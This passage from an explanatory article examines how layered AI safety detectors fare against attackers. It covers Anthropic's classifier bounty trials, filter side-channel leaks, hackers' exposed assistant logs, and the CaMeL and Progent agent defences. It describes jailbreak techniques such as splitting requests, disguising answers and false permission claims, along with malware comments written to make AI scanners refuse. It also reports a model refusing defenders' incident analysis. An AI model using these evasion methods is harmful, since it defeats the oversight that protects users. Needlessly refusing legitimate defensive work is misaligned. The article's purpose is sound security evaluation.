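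Their other main example is a filter that stops a language model from repeating its training data. The filter is a lookup list instead of a trained detector, but it also works by blocking. If the model can't produce text it would normally repeat easily, that text is probably on the list. Debenedetti and colleagues put 1,000 secret cryptographic keys on such a list and recovered about 90% of them, using roughly 340,000 queries on average. They had added the keys only to the filter, not to the model's training data, so the leak came from the filter.

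The researchers assumed that attackers know which filters a system uses. They wanted to exclude what they call "privacy-through-obscurity", which lasts only while the configuration stays secret. Their attack on GitHub Copilot, a commercial programming assistant, worked without that knowledge. They used its filter to infer that the developers had probably last collected training data in October 2021.

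A detector would have neither leak if it judged each request on its own and had no private data to compare it with. In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder advised designers to minimise the mechanisms that several users share and depend on. Both the pooled record of pictures and the detector that kept other agents waiting go against that advice.

### Instructions aimed at the detector

A detector that is a language model may follow instructions in the text it is supposed to judge. McCauley and Schulz (2025), in *Same Model, Different Hat*, used this weakness to get harmful material past OpenAI's Guardrails, a set of safety tools that uses language models as judges. They call using language models this way "inherently flawed", because the same trick can work on both the judge and the model it protects. For someone seeking a forbidden answer, misleading the judge only cancels the detector's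 benefit, since whatever the judge lets through would also have got through without the detector.

The result is different when the main model is the inspector. Security teams now use language models to look for malicious code, and an attacker benefits if the model stops reading the file. A safeguard that makes the model refuse dangerous subjects gives the attacker a way to stop it. ESET's September 2026 report *GuardBreaker* describes a script that a Russia-aligned group used against a target in Ukraine. The group had added a comment asking for help with a nuclear weapon, apparently so that an AI scanner would refuse to continue before it reached the malicious part. ESET doesn't report that this worked.

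Other evidence suggests that such tricks work only some of the time. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, examined 84 malware samples that contained text written to influence AI analysis, not all of it meant to cause a refusal. The most effective techniques changed the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. The text must be readable to work, so a scanner can search for it and treat it as a sign of malware. According to Schneier (2026), in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, forbidden text can disrupt scanners that pass a file to a language model without marking it as untrusted, but conventional checks still work. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) cites a test in which comments claiming that code had passed an audit did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-review models.

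Blocking can also do harm when an agent is trying to repair damage. Willison reports an attack on Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, in a mode where a classifier approves or denies the agent's actions. In a few runs, the classifier let the agent start a malicious program, but when the agent noticed and tried to stop it, the classifier denied the command. The subset argument depends on blocking being harmless, which is usually true for a chatbot's answers but not for every action an agent takes.

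### Ordinary bugs

A detector also comes with software to run it, report its verdicts and handle refusals, and any of that software can have flaws unrelated to machine learning. For example, when Anthropic's classifiers interrupt an answer, the customer's software has to handle an incomplete reply. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* gave customers a fixed piece of text that always triggered a refusal, so that they could test this.

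Anyone could read the documentation, and Frichette's *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* explains how attackers could abuse it. If they planted the text in a document or support ticket that a Claude-based service would read, the service would stop answering. It could keep failing until somebody cleared the conversation, because many services resend earlier messages with each new request. Frichette also lists malware that used the trick. Anthropic had fixed the problem by May 2026.

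The attackers didn't need to know how the classifiers classified text, so making the classifiers more accurate would not have helped. They could use the flaw to interrupt a service but not to get a forbidden answer.

### What developers do because the detector is there

In the subset argument, the two systems differ only in the detector. In practice, a developer who trusts a detector may also relax another safeguard, release a riskier model or test less. The system could then be more dangerous than it would have been without the detector, even if the detector never helps an attacker directly.

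There is some evidence that developers give AI systems more freedom as safeguards improve. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says that a year earlier the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. That level of access is now routine. Anthropic says better safeguards and training have made failures less likely, while the damage a failure could do has grown. Zhou and colleagues write that some commercial programming agents have modes in which a language-model detector replaces human approval.

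Neither source measures whether the extra freedom has led to more harm overall, so that part of the case rests on argument. The access also has benefits, and Anthropic says it granted the access for that reason. A company that uses a better safeguard to get more work done is not necessarily making a mistake.

The risk is that the developer overestimates how much freedom the detector justifies giving the agent. Suppose attacks on an agent succeed 10% of the time without a detector and 2% with one. If the developer then gives the agent more access, and this makes each successful attack five times as damaging, the expected damage per attempt returns to its original level. If successful attacks become ten times as damaging, the expected damage is twice the original level, even though the detector works exactly as measured.

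Now suppose that the 2% came from a static test, and that attackers who know the detector succeed 8% of the time. Against them, the detector offsets only a 25% increase in the damage from a successful attack, not 400%. If the developer expands the system's access enough to increase that damage fivefold, the system is four times as dangerous against informed attackers as the developer would estimate from the test, and more dangerous than it was with the old access and no detector.

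## What have layered detectors achieved against real attackers?

Anthropic's detectors have held up well against hundreds of paid attackers who knew how the system was arranged, although skilled people have beaten most versions given enough time. However, tests by US government investigators and hackers' own records both suggest that common tricks still get past the safeguards on widely used AI systems.

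Many of the experiments described so far gave attackers advantages that few real attackers have, such as a detector's parameters, its confidence scores or unlimited attempts. Supporters of detectors argue that most people who want harmful help from a chatbot know little about its defences and soon give up. The company running the chatbot can also close suspicious accounts and retrain a detector after each successful attack. Fewer people will attempt an attack that takes an expert 30 hours than one that takes five minutes.

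The last point doesn't hold if one person develops a jailbreak and everyone else copies it. A jailbreak that works on almost any question takes no extra work to reuse, so Anthropic built its detectors mainly to stop jailbreaks of that kind.

### Detectors trained from a list of rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) defines a *universal jailbreak* as a method that gets detailed answers to the great majority of harmful questions in a field. The paper concentrates on these jailbreaks because one lucky answer isn't much help to a person without scientific training who wants to make a chemical weapon. That person needs many correct answers and can't tell which answers are wrong.

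The researchers begin with a "constitution", a list in plain language of what the system may and may not help with. For example, it may explain school chemistry but may not help someone obtain restricted chemicals. A language model with no training in refusal then writes requests and answers for every category. Software translates and rewords these examples and adds known jailbreak techniques, while a language model invents further attacks. The researchers also include harmless requests collected from contractors, so the detectors learn what ordinary use looks like. If a new danger appears, they can add it to the list and generate new training data.

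This data trains an input detector and an output detector. The output detector can't wait for a complete answer, because users expect to see the text as the chatbot writes it. After every token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will turn out to be harmful. For an answer of T tokens, its training minimises

λ × (error in predicting the next token) + Σ (error in judging the whole answer from its first T′ tokens)

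The sum runs over every T′ from 1 to T, so training penalises the detector for each position at which it misclassifies the answer. The first term, with weight λ, maintains the detector's ability to predict ordinary language.

In use, the system permanently stops the answer as soon as one estimate crosses the threshold. Training therefore shifts gradually from scoring each position separately to scoring the highest estimate so far. Starting with the highest estimate would make training unstable, because the detector would then learn from only one position.

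### Thousands of hours of paid attacks

Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for each report of a universal jailbreak through HackerOne, a company that organises rewards for finding security flaws. It invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively took part, and asked them to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimated the total effort at about 4,700 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,200 to 7,400. The estimate may be too high because they calibrated it using participants' own reports of their hours.

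The researchers described the system's architecture to the participants, told them which of their answers had counted as successes, and for most of the trial let them resubmit once. The participants did not have the detectors' parameters. The result therefore falls between the success rates of unaware attackers (U) and fully informed attackers (K). Keeping the parameters secret may have helped the defence, but the participants already knew that the detectors existed.

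None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, even when an answer needed only half the detail an unguarded model would give. Nine reports contained answers to more than six questions by that standard. When the researchers required full detail, no report contained answers to more than five, and the most successful participant had answers to six across all their reports.

One report that at first seemed to answer every question had benefited from a bug that let the chatbot send up to 128 more tokens after the output detector flagged an answer. Many of the other high scores came from exploiting the automated grader. Participants reworded a question until it was barely harmful, or got very long answers that happened to include many of the details the grader checked for. Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers would have helped an attacker less than the scores suggest.

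The researchers then took a random tenth of the participants' prompts and ran them with different safeguards in place:

| Safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Main model trained to refuse | about 14% |
| The same, plus input detector | 2% |
| The same, plus input and output detectors | 0.5% |

Training the main model to refuse prevented few of these attacks, and the detectors stopped nearly all the rest. Refusal training prevented so few because participants had often changed the meaning of their questions to get past the detectors, which made the answers less harmful. The output detector stopped three quarters of the otherwise successful attacks that got past the input detector, so the second layer was worth adding here.

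Sharma and colleagues also argue that partial success helps an attacker little in a long process. Their most successful participant got full answers to 60% of the questions. If an attacker has a 60% chance of a full answer at each of ten steps, and partial answers are useless, the chance of completing all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. The researchers' own model, which they call illustrative, gives some credit for partial answers. It also treats the steps as independent, but a real attacker could keep trying a failed step or look for the missing information elsewhere.

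The trial's main weakness is that the system refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service, which is too much for a commercial product. The researchers therefore built a second version with smaller detectors and a longer list of permitted subjects, aimed only at chemical weapons. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, this version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the chatbot. Against automated jailbreaks that included techniques left out of its training, it cut the success rate from 86% to less than 5%.

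But nobody in the bounty programme had attacked this second version, which was usable but had been tested only against ready-made attacks. The version that had resisted human attackers was too strict to use. Anthropic later invited the public to attack a guarded model, and some participants succeeded.

### A cheaper and stronger successor

Further testing exposed two general weaknesses in the 2025 design, according to Cunningham and colleagues' paper on its successor. Attackers could break a harmful request into pieces that looked harmless separately, or get the chatbot to disguise its answer. The successor therefore reads requests and answers together.

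These disguises also make the chatbot less capable. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74% of a set of very hard science questions without them, but 32% and 49% under two attacks that combined the techniques. An attacker who gets past the detectors this way may receive worse advice, and a person without training won't know which parts are wrong. Cunningham and colleagues don't rely on this loss of accuracy for protection, because the difference between the two attacks suggests that somebody could find one that reduces accuracy less.

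Four versions of the detectors went through a similar bounty programme, with eight target questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The table shows costs relative to the older pair of detectors.

| Version | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries by attackers | Computing cost | Share of real traffic refused |
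|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output detectors | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One detector for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small detector, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger detector | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Most of the saving in compute comes from checking in two stages. A lightweight detector checks everything, and a more compute-intensive one checks only what the first one flags. The first can be oversensitive because a false alarm leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

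In the final version, the first stage is a *probe*, which multiplies numbers inside the main model by learned weights and adds them up. The main model has already computed those numbers to write its answer, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one openly available model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate language model. On real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the larger detector. The system then decided those cases with a weighted average, 0.55 × the probe's score + 0.45 × the larger detector's score.

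The low refusal rate matters as much as the cost. In the earlier example of a chatbot that receives 100 attacks among a million requests a day, lowering the false positive rate from 1% to 0.05% would cut false alarms per attack caught from about 105 to about five.

The evidence that the final version is harder to beat is weaker than the table may suggest. Participants found one high-risk vulnerability in about 1,700 hours of work. At the rate per query seen with the older pair, they would have been expected to find 3.7, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The questions and rewards also changed during the programme. It is fairly safe to conclude that the new system costs far less and is not noticeably weaker.

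Universal jailbreaks became rarer but didn't disappear. Four of the 13 vulnerabilities found in the older pair of detectors let attackers get answers to all eight questions at half detail. Participants reported that each of the four took an average of 27 hours to find. They found one universal jailbreak for the single detector, which took 100 hours. They found none for the version with a small detector and a larger one, but experts outside the programme did, with a lot of effort and automated tools. The UK government's AI Security Institute has since found that attackers with only black-box access can get past leading developers' detectors. Cunningham and colleagues report no universal jailbreaks for the final version.

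### Ready-made jailbreaks and ordinary filters

Few developers have Anthropic's budget for detectors. *Jailbreak Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin et al., 2026) tested published jailbreaks on systems with more ordinary filters, and nearly every jailbreak was caught by at least one filter. Earlier studies had often tested the same jailbreaks on a main model alone, so their success rates exaggerated the danger to a product that also has filters.

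The attacks in this test were not designed to evade the filters, so it measures protection against people who copy a known method without adapting it, which probably describes many real attackers. The results are little guide to how the filters would fare against attackers who do adapt, as the adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues showed. Counting an attack as caught if at least one filter flags it is also a generous standard. To get that level of protection, a developer might have to run all the filters and block whatever any of them flagged, which would also combine their false alarms.

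The choice of filter makes a large difference. In BELLS, a benchmark for comparing detectors, general language models that were simply asked whether a request was harmful did better than specialised products. Similarly, in the STACK experiment, the general model Gemma 2 did much better than the purpose-built Llama Guard 4. A specialised product may recognise the form of familiar attacks but not the meaning of the request.

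### Counting the attempts

Even a success rate of 0.5% per attempt gives little protection if attackers can keep trying, but a provider can limit their attempts by closing accounts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each blocked attempt leads to a ban with probability b, the chance that an account succeeds before the provider bans it is

p / (p + (1 − p) × b)

If p is 0.5% and b is 5%, a ban comes after about 20 blocked attempts, and the attacker has about a 9% chance of succeeding before then. The detector is no more accurate than before, but bans limit how many attempts the attacker can make.

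Bans help less if attackers can easily open new accounts. In this example, having ten accounts raises the attacker's chance to 62%. Bans also help less if attackers can practise on a stand-in system. Monitoring therefore works best when opening a new account requires something hard to replace, such as a verified identity, and attackers have no similar detector to practise on.

The STACK researchers attacked Claude Opus 4 with Anthropic's permission, so their 79% success rate shows how well the detectors held up without account monitoring. An outsider would have needed a method that drew less attention or a supply of accounts.

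Providers can also repair a detector once they learn how somebody beat it. Anthropic did this when it replaced its separate detectors with one that reads the whole exchange, after testers found the two weaknesses. Image defences in the older research were rarely repaired this way, since a published design stayed the same while others attacked it. But a provider can repair only the weaknesses it notices, and a detector doesn't flag the attacks that beat it.

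### What hackers' own records show

Attackers rarely publish their methods, but programming assistants keep logs of what their users ask, and some hackers have accidentally exposed these logs online. Cisco Talos, the security research group of the networking company Cisco, found exposed logs from machines running assistants such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. The group published its analysis in August 2026 in *Keep going bro, you've got this*.

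The hackers were the kind of uninformed attackers that supporters have in mind. The researchers found no sophisticated encoding or elaborate tricks, but the hackers still mostly got what they wanted, often just by saying that they owned the target or had permission to test it. Others split a job into small tasks that each looked innocent, or described it in neutral words. One group divided its attacks among more than a dozen AI agents, none of which had the whole plan, and compromised several targets in Southeast Asia. The researchers found almost no sign that any safeguard had reacted.

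Some refusals held but came too late or did little to hinder the attacker. One hacker with a weak grasp of programming asked a model for software to flood a target with internet traffic, claiming it was to test a home network. The model wrote it and began to object only when the hacker's questions made the real purpose obvious. By then, the hacker had a basic working tool and seemed to control nearly 2,000 television devices. A model repeatedly refused to help another hacker look for flaws in other people's apps, so the hacker switched to a model without safety training and later copied a database with more than 1,300 users.

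Cisco Talos doesn't separate the detectors' decisions from the main models' own refusals, so these cases don't show which layer failed. They also can't provide a success rate, because the researchers could study only hackers who were careless enough to expose their files, and people who gave up after a refusal would have left much less to find.

How well a detector works also depends on the subject of the request. Asking for help finding weaknesses in a website is legitimate if the user owns the site and criminal if they don't, and the text may be the same in both cases, so no detector can tell them apart from the text alone. Instructions for a chemical weapon are dangerous whoever asks for them, so Anthropic's results on weapons questions may not carry over to hacking. Checking who the user is, or looking at a whole series of requests together, might do more to prevent criminal hacking than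 a better filter on each request.

The hackers in the logs succeeded without specific knowledge of the safeguards. Like the results of the human competition in *The Attacker Moves Second*, this weakens the claim that layered defences rely on obscurity.

Even so, better safeguards could at least push the hackers towards tools they had so far chosen not to use. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), they mostly used closed models, which run on the developer's own servers. The second hacker's switch showed that models without safeguards were available, so the hackers presumably had some reason to prefer the guarded ones.

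### Government investigators pose as attackers

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested four of the most widely used chatbots in spring 2026 without telling the companies. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released that November, reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all gave investigators information that could help someone plan an attack. Two gave information about building and detonating a bomb, and two about attacking the electrical grid. Each took less than 12 hours. The investigators judged the plans feasible based on research, surveillance of the targets and interviews with experts.

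The safeguards reacted in every case. The chatbots refused requests, and the platforms removed information, while some of them also suspended accounts. The investigators got around all this with common techniques and less than a day of persistence, which is direct evidence against relying on attackers to lose patience.

The result doesn't contradict Anthropic's trials, because it involved conventional bombs and attacks on the grid, whereas Anthropic had trained its strictest detectors on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The information wasn't new, though the chatbots assembled it into plans within hours instead of weeks or months. A company may reasonably block requests about biological weapons more readily than requests about conventional bombs, since stricter filters on common subjects block more honest users. But the public may not know that the protection varies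 so much by subject.

The GAO's summary leaves out how many attempts the investigators made and how many accounts they used, so readers can't tell from it how much the safeguards slowed them down. The GAO had already warned in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) that no current generative AI system was immune to misuse.

### Releases that wait for better filters

Developers now treat detectors as a condition for releasing their most capable models. Sharma and colleagues (2025) wanted safeguards that would allow wide use of models with advanced scientific abilities. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI uses a fast filter to pick out exchanges about a dangerous field such as biology, then a more thorough one to examine them.

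On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which he said were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company had also delayed its own staff's full use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring and controls.

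The pause suggests that Anthropic takes its detectors seriously. A detector has to meet a higher standard if the company would not release the model without it. The alternative is then no release, so every attack that gets through counts against the decision to release. If the company would release the model anyway, every attack the detector stops is a benefit, and cutting attack success from 14% to 0.5% looks excellent. If the release depends on the detector, the company has to decide whether 0.5% is low enough, given how many people will try and what a successful attack would let them do.

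Stricter filters can also hinder defenders. In July 2026, intruders broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the main cloud-based language model its defenders used refused to analyse the evidence. Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* says the refusal delayed the company's response, and calls this burden on defenders a "safety penalty". Attackers in such cases can use models that don't refuse any requests.

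## What kind of test shows whether a layered defence is strong?

A test shows that a layered defence is strong if capable attackers design their attacks specifically to beat it, have plenty of attempts, and still fail or have to spend a lot to succeed. Many published tests don't meet this standard, including some that their designers called adaptive.

### How a weak defence earns a good score

The easiest way to get a good score is to choose the attacks before building the defence. Benchmarks for prompt injection usually come with a set of handwritten attacks, and a detector can do well by recognising their wording. The main model can also raise the score by resisting the attacks itself. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the standard attack from the AgentDojo benchmark against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence. The attack succeeded 0.3% of the time, so a detector that did nothing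 would have looked excellent on that model.

Allowing only a few attempts can also make a defence look stronger than it is. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for adaptive attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 working as a programming agent. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, attackers with a hundred attempts would succeed 99% of the time. Testers therefore have to measure the success rate over many attempts, because they can't calculate it from the rate for one.

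Designers may also mistake a failed attack for proof of strength. *RAISED* (2026) presents a method of training agents to resist prompt injection and tests it with an automated adaptive attack. In most configurations the attack program never succeeded, so it had no successes to learn from. The paper omits this result rather than reporting a success rate of zero, because "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness". It claims only that the method resists fixed attacks.

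A careless test can also make a defence look weaker than it is. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that attack success rose to as much as 50% under adaptive attack for defences that had low rates in fixed tests, including the detector PIGuard. But the fixed attacks covered 420 cases and the adaptive ones only a subset of 40 vulnerable cases, so some of the increase may come from the choice of cases.

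### Thirteen defences that their designers had tested

By 2020, most designers of image defences knew that they should test with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined thirteen recent defences from leading conferences. The designers of most of these defences had tried adaptive attacks, but the researchers broke all thirteen, and the designers of twelve confirmed the results. The new attacks were simpler than the designers' own and used mostly familiar techniques.

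Some designers had not searched long enough for attacks that worked. One defence used a group of classifiers trained to differ from each other, in the hope that no attack would fool them all. Its designers tried several attacks, but these were all similar and took only ten small steps. Under these attacks, the group still classified 48% of pictures correctly. When Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, accuracy fell to 26%. Taking 250 steps lowered it to 10%, and repeating the attack three times lowered it to 7%. A different type of attack, which did not exist when the defence was published, fooled the group on the remaining pictures.

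Other designers had given their attack the wrong goal. One defence had a separate detector for each class, so a picture that the classifier labelled "cat" only had to get past the cat detector. The designers tried to fool every detector at once, which is much harder. Tramèr and colleagues tried each wrong class in turn and kept the one that worked best, which lowered accuracy from 30% to 11%.

Another detector added random noise to each picture and checked how much the classifier's scores changed. Its designers tested it with attacks that produced pictures whose scores changed either more or less than those of clean pictures, so the detector caught them. Tramèr and colleagues altered each picture until its scores matched those of a clean picture from a different class. Accuracy fell to 17%, then to zero when the attack also averaged over the noise.

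A test described as adaptive can still ignore part of the defence. One defence blended each picture with random others and averaged the classifier's predictions. Its designers tested it by averaging several ordinary attacks on the classifier, which did not account for the blending. An attack on the whole process cut accuracy from 57% to 43.9%, barely above the 42.5% the same classifier achieved without the blending.

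In one test, an attack on a defended speech recogniser sometimes failed even when it could change the recording without limit, which was a clear warning that the attack was faulty. After Tramèr and colleagues corrected it, the attack always succeeded and needed only slightly more distortion than an attack on the undefended recogniser.

The researchers conclude that anyone can build a weak defence that stops a known attack, so resisting a list of old attacks is only a basic check. They also argue that no automated tool can replace a person who studies the defence and looks for its weakest part. The leading automated tool of the time had been run on four of the same defences, and it only partly broke two that the researchers broke completely.

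### When the attacker can respond

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, measured how much attackers gain from seeing a model's replies. One language model attacked another in 21 scenarios. In one scenario, the defending model decides which research papers to accept, and the attacker writes an author's reply to reviewers. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and kept its memory of earlier ones, while the defender started each round with no memory of the others.

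Three models played both roles, for a total of 945 contests. The table shows how often each defender had lost by a given round.

| Rounds allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

A test that stopped after the first round would have found almost nothing wrong with any of the models. The attacks' success rate was still rising at round 15, where the researchers stopped to save computing. The defenders had no separate detectors, so the results are evidence about how to test a defence but don't show whether adding layers helps.

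Most of the gain seems to have come from the defender's replies. In a separate comparison on three scenarios, attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the defender's answers won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers with the same number of attempts (15) but no memory won none. No wins in 36 contests is still compatible with a true success rate of almost 10%.

The researchers also saved 62 successful series of attacks and replayed them. The attacks worked again on the same model in 67% of trials, but on a different model in only 12%. A fixed set of attacks developed against one model may therefore make another model look much safer than it is.

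An average can hide a serious weakness. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 8% of contests overall, but in a larger follow-up it revealed a previous user's secret in 30 of 60 contests. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only 3 of 60 in that scenario, but it accepted a research paper because of forged reviews in 26 of 60. A real attacker would choose the scenario where the target is weakest, so a tester should report the result for the worst scenario as well as the average.

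The number of successful attacks also depends on how success is defined. Jain, Hartmann and Li counted 108 under their main criterion, but 152 when they searched everything the defender wrote for forbidden text. Some of the extra cases were real leaks that the main criterion had missed, while in others the defender had only repeated something the attacker wrote.

### What a sound test specifies

A tester first needs a checkable goal, such as getting an agent to pay a particular account. For a chatbot, the goal might be to get full answers to a fixed set of questions, as in Anthropic's trial of its Constitutional Classifiers.

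A test report should state what the attackers knew. Comparing equally skilled attackers who know the design with those who don't shows how much of the protection depends on obscurity.

Knowing more about a defence can make an attack less successful. When Ma and colleagues gave their automated attacker scores from the detector PIGuard and the reasons for each failure, its success rate fell from 28% to 23%. The attacker concentrated on getting past the detector and wrote injections that the agent ignored. A real attacker could have discarded the extra information, so testers should report the result of the most successful attack they tried, even if it was the simplest.

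Attackers' access is separate from their knowledge, so the report should also cover which parts of the system's responses they could see, how many attempts, hours and dollars they had, and whether the provider could close their accounts. Success rates at several budgets are more useful than a rate at only one.

Testers should attack each layer of a layered defence alone, the whole system, and the main model with no detectors. The separate tests show which layers contribute most, but they can't replace the combined test. Alotaibi and Ahmed's six weaker safeguards, for example, did worse together than their separate results suggested. A team that attacks only the whole system might miss the layer-by-layer method that worked in the STACK study.

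All of these tests should use the threshold the product will use, and the report should give the false positive rate on real users' requests at that threshold. Narisetty and colleagues would also record how much slower the system becomes and how often it asks the user to approve an action. A system that constantly asks for approval may not be secure in practice, because people stop reading the requests.

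Finally, a success rate needs a cost beside it. Suppose attackers give up on a target after B attempts, beat a share s of their targets, and need m attempts on average for the ones they beat. Including the attempts they waste on the others, each success takes

m + B × (1 − s) / s

attempts. Leaving out the failures would make a strong defence look much cheaper to beat than it is.

A hypothetical company is choosing between two detectors for an agent that reads and pays invoices. It first tests each detector on 500 known injections. Detector X lets 1% succeed and detector Y lets 6%, so X looks better. The company then hires testers who know both designs. It sets each detector to flag 1% of genuine invoices and gives the testers 100 fraudulent payments to attempt, with up to 200 tries at each payment.

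| | No detector | Detector X | Detector Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known injections that succeed | 40% | 1% | 6% |
| Payments obtained within 200 tries | 90% | 80% | 20% |
| Average tries for those obtained | 5 | 12 | 110 |
| Total tries per success | 27 | 62 | 910 |

Detector X had learned the wording of the known injections, so the testers got past it by writing new ones with different wording. At ten cents a try, a fraudulent payment costs about $6 to obtain against X and $91 against Y. Detector Y is clearly stronger, but $91 won't deter a thief who expects to steal $5,000, so the company still has to limit the number of tries or the size of a payment.

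### Why language models are harder to test

Rando, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) that such tests are much harder to run on language models than on image classifiers. Researchers have no agreed limit on how far an attacker may change a text, so they can't compare defences on equal terms, as they could with images. It also isn't obvious what should count as an attack. For example, a chatbot that repeats a user's harmful passage on request has produced harmful text but told the user nothing new.

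The result of a test also depends on who took part, because the best attacks on language models often come from people. If ten testers fail, the defence may be strong or the testers may have lacked the right idea. An automated attacker gives results that others can repeat, but it may miss what a skilled person would find. Some language models also refuse to attempt certain attacks, as Jain, Hartmann and Li acknowledge. A careful developer would use both human testers and automated attackers, and report the testers' experience and hours as precisely as the program's settings.

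Companies also change their products without announcing it, so outsiders may not be able to repeat a test on the same system. Rando and colleagues accept that complicated defences and "security through obscurity" have helped protect users from harmful content. They worry that the same secrecy prevents the tests that would show how strong the defences are.

Rando and colleagues argue that a rule such as "never explain how to build a bomb" is hard to define and harder to test, because an attacker can split the forbidden explanation into harmless questions. They are replying to researchers who think such absolute rules make the problem easier in one respect than it was for image classifiers, which have to say "guacamole" for some pictures and not for others. Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers who want to understand the science start with narrower problems that they can define exactly.

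Prompt injection against agents comes closer to that than jailbreaking does. The attacker can still write anything, but testers can check directly whether the agent sent the email or made the payment, so they don't need another model to judge how harmful the result was.

### Rules that do not depend on recognising attacks

A developer can also limit what an agent may do, whatever it has read. If ordinary program code allows payments only to accounts that the user has named, a hidden instruction to pay somebody else fails even if it fools every model in the system. The rule does not depend on obscurity, because an attacker gains little from reading it. Narisetty and colleagues compare this with how programmers stopped an older attack, in which people typed database commands into web forms. Programmers set the structure of each command before adding the user's text, so they no longer had to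 recognise malicious text.

CaMeL and Progent both use ordinary code to check each action. In CaMeL, one language model receives only the user's request and writes a program to carry it out. A second model reads untrusted material but can't use any tools. Ordinary code runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks every action against fixed rules. Progent checks each action against a list of permitted tools and inputs, but a language model writes the list and can extend it during the task, so attackers can try to fool that model.

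Ma and colleagues compared such systems with detectors, using an automated attacker that didn't know which defence was in place and learned only how often its injections worked. The table gives results for agents built on GPT-4o-mini. DataFilter is a language model that deletes suspected injections from what the agent reads.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the adaptive attack |
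|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 59% | 52% |
| PIGuard | 44% | 0% | 28% |
| Protect AI | 47% | 7% | 15% |
| DataFilter | 65% | 13% | 33% |
| Progent | 63% | 8% | 8% |
| CaMeL | 26% | 0% | 0% |

With no defence, the adaptive attack did worse than the fixed one, partly because the researchers did not let it reuse the fixed attack. Adapting helped against all three defences that look for injections, but not against Progent or CaMeL. Across five main models, no attack on CaMeL succeeded more than 1.8% of the time. But with CaMeL, the agent completed fewer than half as many tasks as it did without a defence.

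How much Progent reduces task completion depends on the type of task. On a second benchmark with more open-ended tasks, it cut the share of tasks completed from 47% to 7% with GPT-4o-mini, and from 37% to 2% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. With ROPE, a newer system from several of the same researchers, the two models completed 43% and 25% of tasks respectively, and attacks succeeded at most 3% of the time.

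Narisetty and colleagues pointed out in June 2026 that developers had tested rules of this kind mainly against fixed attacks, as they had tested the detectors that later failed. Progent's designers had tried some adaptive attacks, so Narisetty and colleagues repeated that work with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, as the agent. They described the malicious action as a routine step that already had permission, hoping that the model writing Progent's list would allow it.

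Averaged over three groups of office tasks and three runs, ordinary attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. The adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time. This low rate is encouraging, but the attack may have been weak. The researchers suspect that making the instruction sound routine also made the agent less likely to follow it. In one of the three groups, no attack succeeded even without a defence, so only the other two can show whether the defence helps.

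Progent also lowered the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 45% to 27%, and required about 15 times as many calls to a language model. Narisetty and colleagues tested one defence, one weak agent and one style of adaptive attack. They did not try attacks that use the models' parameters, or attacks that achieve their goal using only actions the rules allow. They left stronger agents and other systems, including CaMeL, for later work. Their company, LaunchSafe, is building its own security tools on the same principle, so independent tests would be especially useful.

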